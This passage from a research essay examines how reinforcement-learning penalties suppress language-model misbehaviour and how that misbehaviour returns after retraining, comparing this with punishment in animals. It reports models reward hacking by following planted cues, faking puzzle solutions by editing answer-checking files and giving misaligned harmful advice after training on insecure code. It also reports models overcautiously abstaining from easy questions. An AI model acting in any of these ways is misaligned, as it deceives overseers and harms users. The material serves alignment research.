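| Does something else | 0.05 | −1 × (0 − 0.05) = +0.05 | 0.06 |

To get the last column, multiply each earlier probability by e raised to the change in its logit, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. (Real training takes much smaller steps.)

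The changes in the logits always add up to zero, so the penalty shifts whatever it removes from cheating to the alternatives. It contains no information about which alternative is right. Honest solving gained the most only because it was already the more likely of the two. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that when several outputs are likely, penalizing one moves most of its lost probability to the other likely outputs.

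The same rule can cause a penalty to make cheating more likely. If the model does "something else" and is penalized for it, the probability of cheating rises from 0.70 to 0.81, while that of honest solving falls from 0.25 to 0.18. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as the "squeezing effect", in which penalizing an unlikely output concentrates probability on the output that was already most likely. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the effect is stronger when the penalized output is less likely. A scoring program that penalizes a rare fault but not a common form of cheating could therefore make that cheating more common.

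A penalty changes the probabilities of a language model's outputs, but softmax never gives any output a probability of exactly zero. Penalizing one output also raises the probability of others, including outputs that earlier penalties had made rare. This is a problem for the view that penalties close off bad behavior piece by piece. Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without new experiments, that "adding a new prohibition never re-opens a previously closed region" of possible responses. That is true of a list of rules, but not of penalties that change probabilities.

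### When the behavior becomes rare

If the probability of cheating is 0.01, a single penalized cheat changes the cheating logit by 0.99, more than three times as much as in the first example. But the model has to cheat before it can be penalized. If cheating scores −1, everything else scores 0, and there is no baseline, the average change in the cheating logit is the probability of cheating, p, multiplied by the change after each cheat. This average is proportional to p(1 − p).

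| Probability of cheating | Push after one cheat | Average push per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | about 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | about 0.001 |

Once cheating is rare, each halving of its probability takes about twice as many training answers as the one before. If the model stops cheating altogether in training, the penalty has no further effect. This is also true with group-relative scoring, which changes the size of the updates but cannot penalize a cheat that never occurs.

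In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model for clinical counseling with penalties that changed during training. Every five training steps, a second model looked for bad habits that the main reward seemed to favor, such as stacking several questions into one, and wrote penalties for them. The system retired a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggered it. Several rare habits disappeared within a few steps, and the system retired their penalties. The most common habits became much rarer but persisted at low rates until the end of training. The main reward probably still favored these habits, so the model was both rewarded and penalized for them, like a rat that gets both food and a shock when it presses a lever.

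The rare habits may still have had a small probability after they disappeared. Each training step used 512 responses, so a habit that occurs once in 1,000 responses would be missing from about 60 percent of steps. But a behavior that the model doesn't produce can't earn a reward. The model could therefore go on avoiding a behavior that would now score well, like the rat that never presses the lever again and so never finds out that it is safe.

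In *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), penalties nearly stopped a model from answering easy trivia questions that it could still usually answer correctly. The model earned one point for a right answer, lost points for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The training questions included enough hard ones that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time.

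Training of this kind often includes an "anchor", a term that pulls the model back toward its original behavior. One might expect the anchor to have restored answering, but Che and colleagues show that its pull also contains the factor p(1 − p). As answering became rare, the pull toward the old behavior therefore disappeared together with the effect of the scores.

*RLVP* (2026) describes a similar danger. When penalties become the main source of learning, the model can fall into an "inaction trap", avoiding every penalty by doing nothing useful.

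### Shared weights

The example with three outputs treats each logit as a separate number, but a real model computes all its logits from the same weights. A weight change that makes one answer less likely therefore also affects other answers, including answers to other prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) expresses how training on one prompt changes the model's predictions for another as a product of three terms: the push on the logits for the first prompt, a measure of how similarly the two prompts' logits depend on the weights, and a conversion from changes in logits to changes in probability. If the similarity term is zero, penalizing cheating on the first prompt does not change cheating on the second.

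The effect of a penalty can spread from some questions to others. Che and colleagues' model lost points mainly on the hard questions, but it stopped answering the easy ones too. When the researchers removed the effect of the hard-question scores and kept everything else the same, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found the same kind of spread in small programs that play games. In one example, a corridor leads to a staircase. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. Because the program uses the same weights in both places, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, where it is the only way forward, before the program has ever reached the staircase.

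Because outputs share weights, an output's probability also does not show what has changed inside the model. Two models might each cheat in 1 percent of their answers, one because it has lost whatever allowed it to cheat, and the other because it has kept all of that but acquired a tendency to start its answers differently. The example with three outputs does not capture this difference because it has no internal parts.

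In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a small model's features at 13 points during training on mathematics. Features are patterns of internal activity that researchers can match to recognizable content. The changes were small and gradual, and most of them involved about ten features in the layers nearest the output. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned arithmetic symbols and layout, such as the start of a new step. When they strengthened these features in the original model, the researchers reproduced about 80 percent of the improvement from training.

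These results suggest that short training can change a model's answers considerably while leaving most of its internal workings unchanged. But the training rewarded right answers as well as penalizing wrong ones, so the results do not isolate the effect of penalties. Longer training also modestly improved reasoning itself.

### Training on wrong answers alone

In June 2025, Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of penalties. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. One version of the training changed the weights only in response to wrong answers, each scored −1, and another only in response to right answers. They then tested the models on new problems from the same collection (MATH) and from two competitions (AIME 2025 and AMC23).

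They measured Pass@k, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table shows Pass@1 followed by Pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO is a standard method that uses both right and wrong answers.

| Test | Before training | Wrong answers only | Right answers only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.2 / 96.9 | 75.7 / 96.9 | 74.1 / 91.2 | 76.3 / 95.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 10.3 / 50.0 |
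| AMC23 | 41.0 / 100.0 | 60.9 / 100.0 | 62.6 / 92.5 | 61.7 / 97.5 |

Training on wrong answers alone improved Pass@1 almost as much as GRPO did. It also kept Pass@256 at least as high as before, whereas training on right answers alone lowered it on all three tests. The AIME figures are less certain because that test has only 30 problems, so the rise from 46.7 to 53.3 percent amounts to two problems.

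Zhu and colleagues explain the improvement by much the same mechanism as in the cheating example. A penalty lowers the probability of a wrong step and raises the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. If the model already favored a correct step among those alternatives, that step gains the most. The updates stop when the errors stop, so the rest of the model's knowledge stays largely unchanged. Rewarding right answers instead concentrates probability on the solutions the model happened to find first.

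(Their formula makes the push after each penalized token proportional to p(1 − p), while Li's makes it proportional to 1 − p. The difference arises because they differentiate the token's probability and Li differentiates its logarithm. The objective that they used in training divides by the token's earlier probability, which initially brings the push back to 1 − p.)

This explanation applies only if the model can already produce a good alternative. *ExPO* (2025) likewise argues that penalties alone are ineffective unless the model already gives correct outputs a high probability. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three models only by penalizing wrong answers. This worked fairly well for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models that Zhu and colleagues had used, but it damaged the reasoning of a second model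 and eventually made a third, Qwen3-8B-Base, produce garbled text. Tang, Zhan and colleagues suggest that repeated penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after hundreds of training steps.

### Why better answers do not show that the wrong ones are gone

Training that only penalized wrong answers suppressed errors in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did not eliminate them. The model still failed on about 24 percent of its single attempts at MATH problems.

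Pass@k also cannot show whether training has eliminated a particular wrong answer, because it measures only whether a right one appears. A model that solves a problem in 60 percent of its attempts and one that solves it in 95 percent will both almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. A better test would be to record the wrong answers a model gave before training, then sample many answers after training and count how often the old ones recur. A wrong answer with a probability of 1 percent would appear at least once in 256 attempts about 92 percent of the time.

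Zhu and colleagues' test settings would make rare errors harder to find. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they lowered the temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens, from 1.0 in training to 0.6 in testing. At each step, they also kept only enough of the most likely tokens to cover 95 percent of the probability. If one token had a probability of 99 percent and a wrong one had 1 percent, the wrong one could never appear. These settings are reasonable for measuring accuracy, but they would hide a suppressed response.

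Du and colleagues found 29 problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose the most likely token, but got right afterward. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once. The original model could therefore already produce correct solutions, but with a lower probability. Wrong answers could likewise remain possible at a lower probability after penalties, though Du and colleagues did not test this.

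### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Estes thought that punished rats recover as their fear of the box fades. The update rule for a language model requires no fear, or any other temporary state that could fade. The penalty is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the weights, and the model usually does not receive it as input. A rat feels the shock, and can also take it as a sign that food is unavailable. Two of the main explanations for recovery in animals therefore have no obvious counterpart in this kind of training. (Whether a language model could have something like fear is a separate question, which the update rule does not settle.)

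A rat also keeps learning after the shocks stop, whereas developers normally keep a model's weights fixed once training ends, so the same prompt produces the same probabilities a year later. With fixed weights, neither the end of penalties nor the passage of time can cause recovery. A rare behavior will still appear if enough people use the model. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, it will appear about a thousand times in ten million answers, but this is not recovery, because the probability has not changed.

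For a penalized behavior to become more likely again, something else has to change. Further training can alter the weights, or a different prompt can produce different probabilities from the same weights, somewhat as moving a rat to another box can bring back lever pressing. (Developers can also raise the temperature, which makes all unlikely outputs more common.)

In a single run with a larger model, Che and colleagues saw the model start answering easy questions again during further training. Its median probability of answering them stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then rose to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The penalties for wrong answers were still in force, so removing them could not have caused the change. Answering easy questions had earned points throughout, so the rare answers the model still gave could slowly strengthen the behavior. If the researchers had stopped training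 at step 6,000, the model would have kept declining to answer.

The continued absence of a punished behavior is weaker evidence of elimination in a model with fixed weights than in a rat. A rat that avoids a lever for two weeks without shocks has had time for its fear to fade, but the model doesn't change over two weeks of similar prompts, so even the weakest suppression would last.

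## Which training settings keep a penalized behavior from returning?

A rat may start pressing a lever again once the shocks stop, whereas a language model with fixed weights doesn't change when its penalties end. But developers often train a released model further, which can bring back a suppressed behavior. In reactivation tests, researchers suppress a behavior, train the model again on that behavior or on something unrelated, and measure how much of the suppressed behavior returns.

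He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of suppression in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained two kinds of model to misbehave, so they knew which behaviors they were trying to suppress.

### A model that cheats on a cue

One kind of model learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions. In four-fifths of its 2,000 training examples, the question included a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor chose E, and the sample answer followed the cue. The researchers then asked the model 200 new questions, each with and without a cue. They took the questions it answered correctly without the cue and measured cheating as the percentage on which it switched to the cued wrong answer when the cue was present.

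After this training, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, cheated on 70.3 percent of these questions, up from 26.1 percent.

He and colleagues then used 1,000 other questions with cues to suppress the cheating. Their main methods were:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, which trains the model to imitate sample answers. Here the samples ignored the cue and reasoned to the right option, and no answer received a penalty.
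- **GRPO**, in which the model wrote four answers to each question. A right answer scored +1, the planted answer −1 and any other wrong answer −0.2.
- **PEARL**, a version of GRPO that also trains from partly completed misbehavior. The researchers cut off saved cheating answers at random points and had the model continue them. Only the continuation received a score.
- **Prefix-SFT**, which also starts from cut-off cheating answers but trains the model to imitate a written recovery.

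Finally, they retrained the suppressed models on the original cheating examples. The table shows the percentage of cheating in GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | Before retraining | After 500 examples | After 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 |

None of the methods eliminated cheating. PEARL held up best, and even after 2,000 cheating examples its model followed the cue less often than the original GPT-OSS-20B had.

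The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of penalties, because GRPO and PEARL also rewarded right answers. But SFT used no penalties, and its model returned to almost the same rate of cheating as the GRPO model, so adding penalties for wrong answers did not noticeably improve durability on this task. Gradient ascent came closest to using penalties alone. It directly lowers the probability of the sample cheating answers while training the model to keep answering ordinary questions. It left cheating at 44.7 percent even before retraining.

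Prefix-SFT also showed the model partly completed cheating, so that alone doesn't explain PEARL's advantage. Some of the advantage may come from more practice, because PEARL used up to three times as many sampled answers as GRPO. When He and colleagues doubled GRPO's group size from four answers to eight, the cheating rate after 2,000 examples was over 20 percent, compared with 36.3 percent for the smaller group.

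Training on unrelated material also brought back some cheating. After training on 6,000 math and coding examples, the cheating rate rose from 5.9 to 11.1 percent for SFT, from 6.6 to 12.4 percent for GRPO and from 2.0 to 4.1 percent for PEARL. The rate roughly doubled in each case, and PEARL ended lowest because it had started lowest.

The ranking changed with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. PEARL and SFT were both at about 7.5 percent after 500 cheating examples, but SFT was more durable after 2,000. He and colleagues suggest that SFT benefited from examples aimed directly at the cue. That cannot be the whole explanation, because SFT used the same kind of examples on GPT-OSS-20B, where PEARL was more durable.

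### A model that misbehaves more widely

He and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. As in earlier research, this made the model give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, when told that the user was bored, a model suggested expired medications. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. Answers below 30 counted as misaligned, and 29.5 percent of answers fell below that cutoff.

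This behavior has no cue that training could target, so the researchers used 500 general questions with safe, helpful sample answers. For GRPO and PEARL, the rating served as the score. The researchers then retrained each model on the insecure code. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from each model and from an original GPT-OSS-20B that had never misbehaved in this way before training on the same code. The GRPO and PEARL models in the table had a short round of SFT first.

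| Model | Before | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.45 | 13.31 | 19.11 | 26.52 |
| SFT | 3.83 | 7.21 | 10.48 | 14.82 |
| GRPO | 3.15 | 4.30 | 5.52 | 6.28 |
| PEARL | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.42 | 1.67 |

PEARL's suppression hardly weakened. More practice does not fully explain this, since GRPO with the same number of sampled answers reached 1.50 percent after 18,000 examples, compared with 0.12 percent for PEARL, when neither model had the short round of SFT. Training on unrelated reasoning problems did not bring the misbehavior back with any method.

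The original model picked up the misbehavior faster than any of the three models that had misbehaved before. When a rat relearns a behavior more slowly than a beginner learns it, something must be interfering. Similarly, the safety training must have added some resistance to the misbehavior, whether or not the earlier misbehavior had left a trace.

To test whether any of the old learning survived, researchers would need to give the original model the same safety training and then train it on the insecure code. If it resisted better than the suppressed models, some of the old learning had probably survived. He and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they do show that not every kind of extra training protects a model. Training the model to recognize its own writing left it at 25.68 percent after 18,000 examples, almost the same as the original.

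### Counterparts of the animal variables

The conditions that affected punishment in animals have rough counterparts in the training of language models. In the table, "tested" means researchers have varied the setting while suppressing a behavior and then checked whether it returned. "Partly tested" means they have measured only how much the behavior decreased, or have studied its return after a different kind of training.

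| Condition in animals | Counterpart in training | Effect on return |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Size of the penalty | Partly tested |
| Intensity | Learning rate, number of updates, pull toward a reference model | Partly tested |
| Immediacy | Scoring the offending step instead of the whole output | Conjectural |
| Consistency | Share of bad outputs that receive a penalty | Partly tested |
| Rewarded alternative | Good outputs in the same group | Partly tested |
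| Strength of the response | Amount of earlier training in the behavior | Partly tested |
| Remaining motive | Whether later training still rewards the behavior | Partly tested |
| Range of contexts | Variety of prompts and partly completed outputs | Tested |

### The size of the penalty

A stronger shock suppresses lever pressing more, so one might expect a score of −2 to suppress cheating more than a score of −1. In GRPO it may make no difference. GRPO turns each score r into an advantage A by subtracting the average score of the group and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are:

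A = (r − average) / standard deviation

Suppose a model writes four answers and one cheats. The table shows what happens if the good answers score +1 and the cheating answer scores either −1 or −2.

| Score for cheating | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage of the cheating answer | Advantage of each good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| −2 | 0.25 | 1.30 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

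The harsher score moves the cheating answer further from the average, but it also increases the standard deviation by the same factor. *ViRA* (2026) gives the general rule that adding a constant to every score in a group, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. *SetGRPO* (2026) confirms this on saved groups of answers.

When only two scores are possible, the advantages depend only on q, the share of good answers in the group. The formulas in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) give a bad answer an advantage of −√(q / (1 − q)) and a good one √((1 − q) / q). Bad answers are therefore penalized more when they are rarer. In a group of four, a bad answer's advantage is −0.58 if three answers are bad and −1.73 if only one is. This is a little like raising a shock gradually, except that the update rule has no equivalent of an animal learning to tolerate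 the shocks.

A developer who wants the size of the penalty to matter can skip dividing by the standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this preserves differences in scale. In the example, the cheating answer's advantage would be −1.5 with the milder score and −2.25 with the harsher one.

The size of the penalty can also matter when there are more than two possible scores, because it then determines how cheating ranks against honest failure. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to write programs, using a prompt that permitted shortcuts. A program earned 1 point for passing the visible tests and 0 for failing. A detector estimated the probability that the model had cheated, and the researchers multiplied this estimate by 0.5, 1, 2 or 10 and subtracted the result from the score.

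The first three columns of numbers below follow from GRPO's formula for a group with one honest success, two honest failures and one cheat that passes, assuming the detector is certain about the cheat. The last column gives the percentage of passing solutions that cheated when Jiang and colleagues tested their models on new problems.

| Deduction | Advantage of cheating | Advantage of honest failure | Advantage of honest success | Measured cheating (%) |
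|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.30 | −0.90 | +1.51 | 81.3 |
| 1 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | 29.8 |
| 2 | −1.41 | 0.00 | +1.41 | 2.4 |
| 10 | −1.72 | +0.49 | +0.74 | 2.7 |

(The runs with a deduction of 2 used a slightly different set of training problems.)

The cheating rate was 82 to 91 percent without any deduction. A deduction of 0.5 barely lowered it because a cheat still scored higher than an honest failure. In the example, the cheat's advantage is still positive, so training makes cheating more likely, and the deduction is not a penalty in the sense used here. Once cheating ranks below honest failure, a larger deduction adds little. This is a threshold, like the narrow range of currents in which rats went from pressing almost normally to not pressing at all, but it comes from the scoring rule rather than the learner's sensitivity.

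The threshold also depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles that a model could either solve or fake by editing the files that checked its answer. An honest solution earned 1, a failure 0, and a fake 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the penalty. Faking always scored better than failing, yet all three penalties brought the rate of faking below 20 percent, and larger penalties worked better. This is probably because the model became good at the puzzles. When most answers in a group are honest solutions, a fake scores below average even with a small deduction. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, only 5 to 8 percent of attempts passed honestly when there was no penalty.

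Models can also respond differently to the same penalty. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes training two models to turn written descriptions into business diagrams. Valid diagrams scored between 0 and 1 for quality, and invalid ones scored either 0 or −1. The −1 score was essential for Qwen 2.5 14B, which otherwise tended to produce the same few templates, but it made no measurable difference for Llama 3.1 8B.

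None of these experiments tested whether retraining the models would bring the behavior back. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that varies the size of a penalty, ends the penalty and then tests whether the behavior returns. Zhu and colleagues isolated penalties by training only on wrong answers, but they measured accuracy and did not check whether old errors came back.

### Learning rate, updates and the reference model

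Two other settings, the learning rate and the number of updates, may correspond better to the intensity of a shock because they determine how far training moves the weights. A third setting, the pull toward a reference model, keeps the weights or the outputs close to those of an earlier version of the model.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied these settings in small models trained on an artificial grammar, in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. The researchers continued training on text that used only some of the grammar's rules, for example three of every six. The models soon stopped producing text with the other rules, but they could still interpret such text and predict what came next when it appeared in the prompt. They lost this ability only after many times more training.

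The number of updates needed to suppress a rule is inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the number needed to wear away the model's internal representation of it is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. If suppression takes 1,000 updates and wearing away the representation takes 100,000, then at a tenth of the learning rate they would take 10,000 and 10 million. A developer who uses a low learning rate and stops when the behavior disappears would therefore leave more of the representation intact.

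A pull toward the original weights delayed or prevented this loss. That helps preserve a model's abilities, but if the original model misbehaves, the pull could also preserve the behavior that developers want to remove. He and colleagues set the pull to zero in their cheating experiment, so their results don't show its effect. Luo and colleagues trained only by imitation, and penalties might wear away representations at a different rate.

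A behavior that is suppressed quickly can still return. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares three methods of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular facts. One method, SCRUB, suppressed the facts much sooner than the other two, but further training on harmless text brought them back completely. That text had a similar sentence structure to the original examples. Text on the same topic was much less effective, and it revived nothing after 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent.

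### Which step, and how often

Training usually penalizes a model only after it has finished its answer. The delay itself doesn't weaken the penalty, as it would weaken a shock, because the training algorithm has a record of every token. But ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In He and colleagues' cheating examples, most of the reasoning was sound and only a few sentences used the cue, so penalizing the whole answer would also discourage the sound reasoning. This partly evens out over many answers, because the same sound reasoning also appears in correct ones.

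Penalizing only the sentence where the model acts on the cue would be the closest counterpart to an immediate shock. PEARL partly does this by leaving the copied beginning of a cheating answer out of the update, but everything the model writes afterwards still gets the same advantage. We can only guess whether penalizing a single step makes suppression last longer.

There is a little more evidence on how consistently the penalty is applied. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used labels to decide which programs to penalize for cheating, and made a random share of the labels wrong. More accurate labels led to less cheating during training. They estimate that 90 percent accuracy made cheating score lower than an honest attempt, with an average of 0.8 points compared with about 1.25.

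A model earns the full reward whenever its cheating goes unpenalized. This resembles Linden's experiment, in which rats' running became more persistent when they found food despite occasional shocks. Nobody seems to have checked whether occasional penalties also make a model's misbehavior more persistent.

### A good answer in the same group

GRPO depends on rewarded alternatives even more directly than punishment does, because it can only compare the answers in a group with each other. If every answer in a group cheats, they all get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) describes a training run in which 69 percent of groups of four answers produced no update because the answers were all right or all wrong.

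He and colleagues saw what may be an extreme case with Qwen3-4B. When they applied GRPO directly to the cheating model, it still cheated on 74.8 percent of the questions that counted, and its accuracy on questions without cues fell from 46.8 to 25.1 percent. After one round of SFT as a warmup, GRPO reduced cheating to 1.3 percent. They explain that the warmup led the model to produce some honest answers, which GRPO could then reinforce.

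The scoring may have made the collapse worse. Suppose that three answers follow the cue and score −1, while the fourth picks some other wrong option and scores −0.2. The average is −0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the fourth answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a right answer would have received in its place. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes more generally how normalization can turn a tiny difference in score into a full-sized advantage when every attempt in a group fails. PEARL discards wrong answers that don't follow the cue, to avoid rewarding them by accident, and it suppressed cheating in Qwen3-4B to 1.6 percent without a warmup.

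The collapsed model may have kept its ability to answer. After the model trained on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems, its accuracy without cues rose to 50.8 percent and its cheating fell to 5.2 percent. The problems may have taught it something new, but they contained no examples of ignoring a cue.

A warmup does not always help suppression last. GPT-OSS-20B could already give good answers on the insecure-code task. After 18,000 retraining examples, 3.22 percent of its answers were misaligned if it had been trained with GRPO without a warmup, compared with 6.28 percent if a warmup came first. Good alternatives seem to matter most when the model would otherwise rarely produce them.

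### Earlier training and remaining incentives

The stronger a behavior is before suppression, the more easily it should return. Khalifa and colleagues offer indirect evidence from a behavior that was rare but had never been penalized. They trained models to imitate about 15,600 sample solutions to their puzzles, of which 1.2 percent were fakes. The models hardly ever faked a solution afterwards, but when the researchers rewarded any solution that passed the check, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached faking rates of 80 to 90 percent during training.

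In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of samples at 2,000 and made 5, 10 or 20 percent of them fakes. With 5 percent, faking took longer to emerge in all three small models. It also leveled off at a lower rate in two of them, but in the third it eventually reached about 80 percent regardless of the share of fakes. So a larger share made the behavior return sooner, but not always at a higher rate.

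The same experiments show that a remaining incentive matters, because a behavior that looks almost absent can become dominant once training rewards it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) likewise reports that cheating rebounds during training when honest rewards are scarce, which is similar to Solomon's point about hungry animals with no other source of food. Neither experiment first suppressed the behavior with penalties and then rewarded it.

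### Retraining as reacquisition, new prompts as renewal

Retraining a model on its old misbehavior resembles reacquisition, in which a rat's lever presses earn food again. But a frightened rat may never press the lever and discover that the food is back, whereas He and colleagues trained the model to imitate complete examples of cheating. Cheating could therefore return even if the model never produced it on its own. Rewarding the model whenever it cheated would be closer to the animal test, because a behavior that never occurs can't be rewarded. A model might not resume cheating under that test but still relearn it from He and colleagues' examples.

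The result also depends on the learning rate used in retraining. He and colleagues tried three rates, the highest 20 times the lowest. PEARL generally remained the most durable method, but at the highest rate all the methods deteriorated badly on the cheating task after 2,000 examples.

Changing the prompt resembles renewal, in which Bouton's rats pressed again as soon as they left the box where they had been punished. This suggests that training should suppress a behavior in as many contexts as possible. PEARL's cut-off answers also change the context, since a model processes the words it has already written as part of its prompt. The comparison between PEARL and GRPO with equal numbers of answers supports training in more contexts for the insecure-code model.

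He and colleagues also asked the insecure-code models 48 new questions. Before retraining, 4.7 percent of answers were misaligned for SFT, 3.1 percent for GRPO and 1.6 percent for PEARL. These rates were close to those on the original eight questions, so new questions alone revived little of the misbehavior. After retraining on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rates rose to 10.4, 5.9 and 2.0 percent.

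Asking these models for code again would be a closer match to returning a rat to its training box, because they had learned to misbehave on coding requests, while the suppression used general questions. He and colleagues do not report whether the suppressed models still wrote insecure code.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the penalty's effect carried over to a different task. They penalized faking only on the arithmetic puzzles, then gave the model standard programming problems. The largest penalty reduced cheating on those problems from 38 to 15 percent of the solutions that passed, but the original model had cheated in only 3 percent of such solutions.

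### Relearning compared with learning for the first time

A capable model may learn a behavior for the first time as quickly as a suppressed behavior returns, so a return after a little retraining doesn't show that the old learning was still there. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without scoring their predictions of how to respond to check. When the researchers restored this part of the training, the models reached the target level with less than 1 percent of the data that an untrained model needed. Most of this reduction came from the models' general knowledge of chess.

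The fair comparison is therefore with a similar model that never had the behavior. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) makes this comparison for invented facts that a model had learned and then partly forgotten during later training. Relearning them took about 18 percent fewer updates than learning new ones, a modest saving. Khalifa and colleagues found a much larger difference when they removed the fakes, which made up 1.2 percent of the sample solutions, and repeated the rest of the training. Faking then stayed near zero, even though it still earned a full reward. Neither comparison involved a behavior that penalties had suppressed.

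In He and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, the models suppressed with GRPO and PEARL relearned the misbehavior more slowly than the original model first learned it. Their cheating experiment did not compare relearning with first learning. The original GPT-OSS-20B already followed the cue on 26.1 percent of the questions that counted, and training it on 2,000 cheating examples might have raised that to 35 percent or more. If so, the return of cheating after SFT and GRPO would not show that any of the earlier training in cheating had survived.
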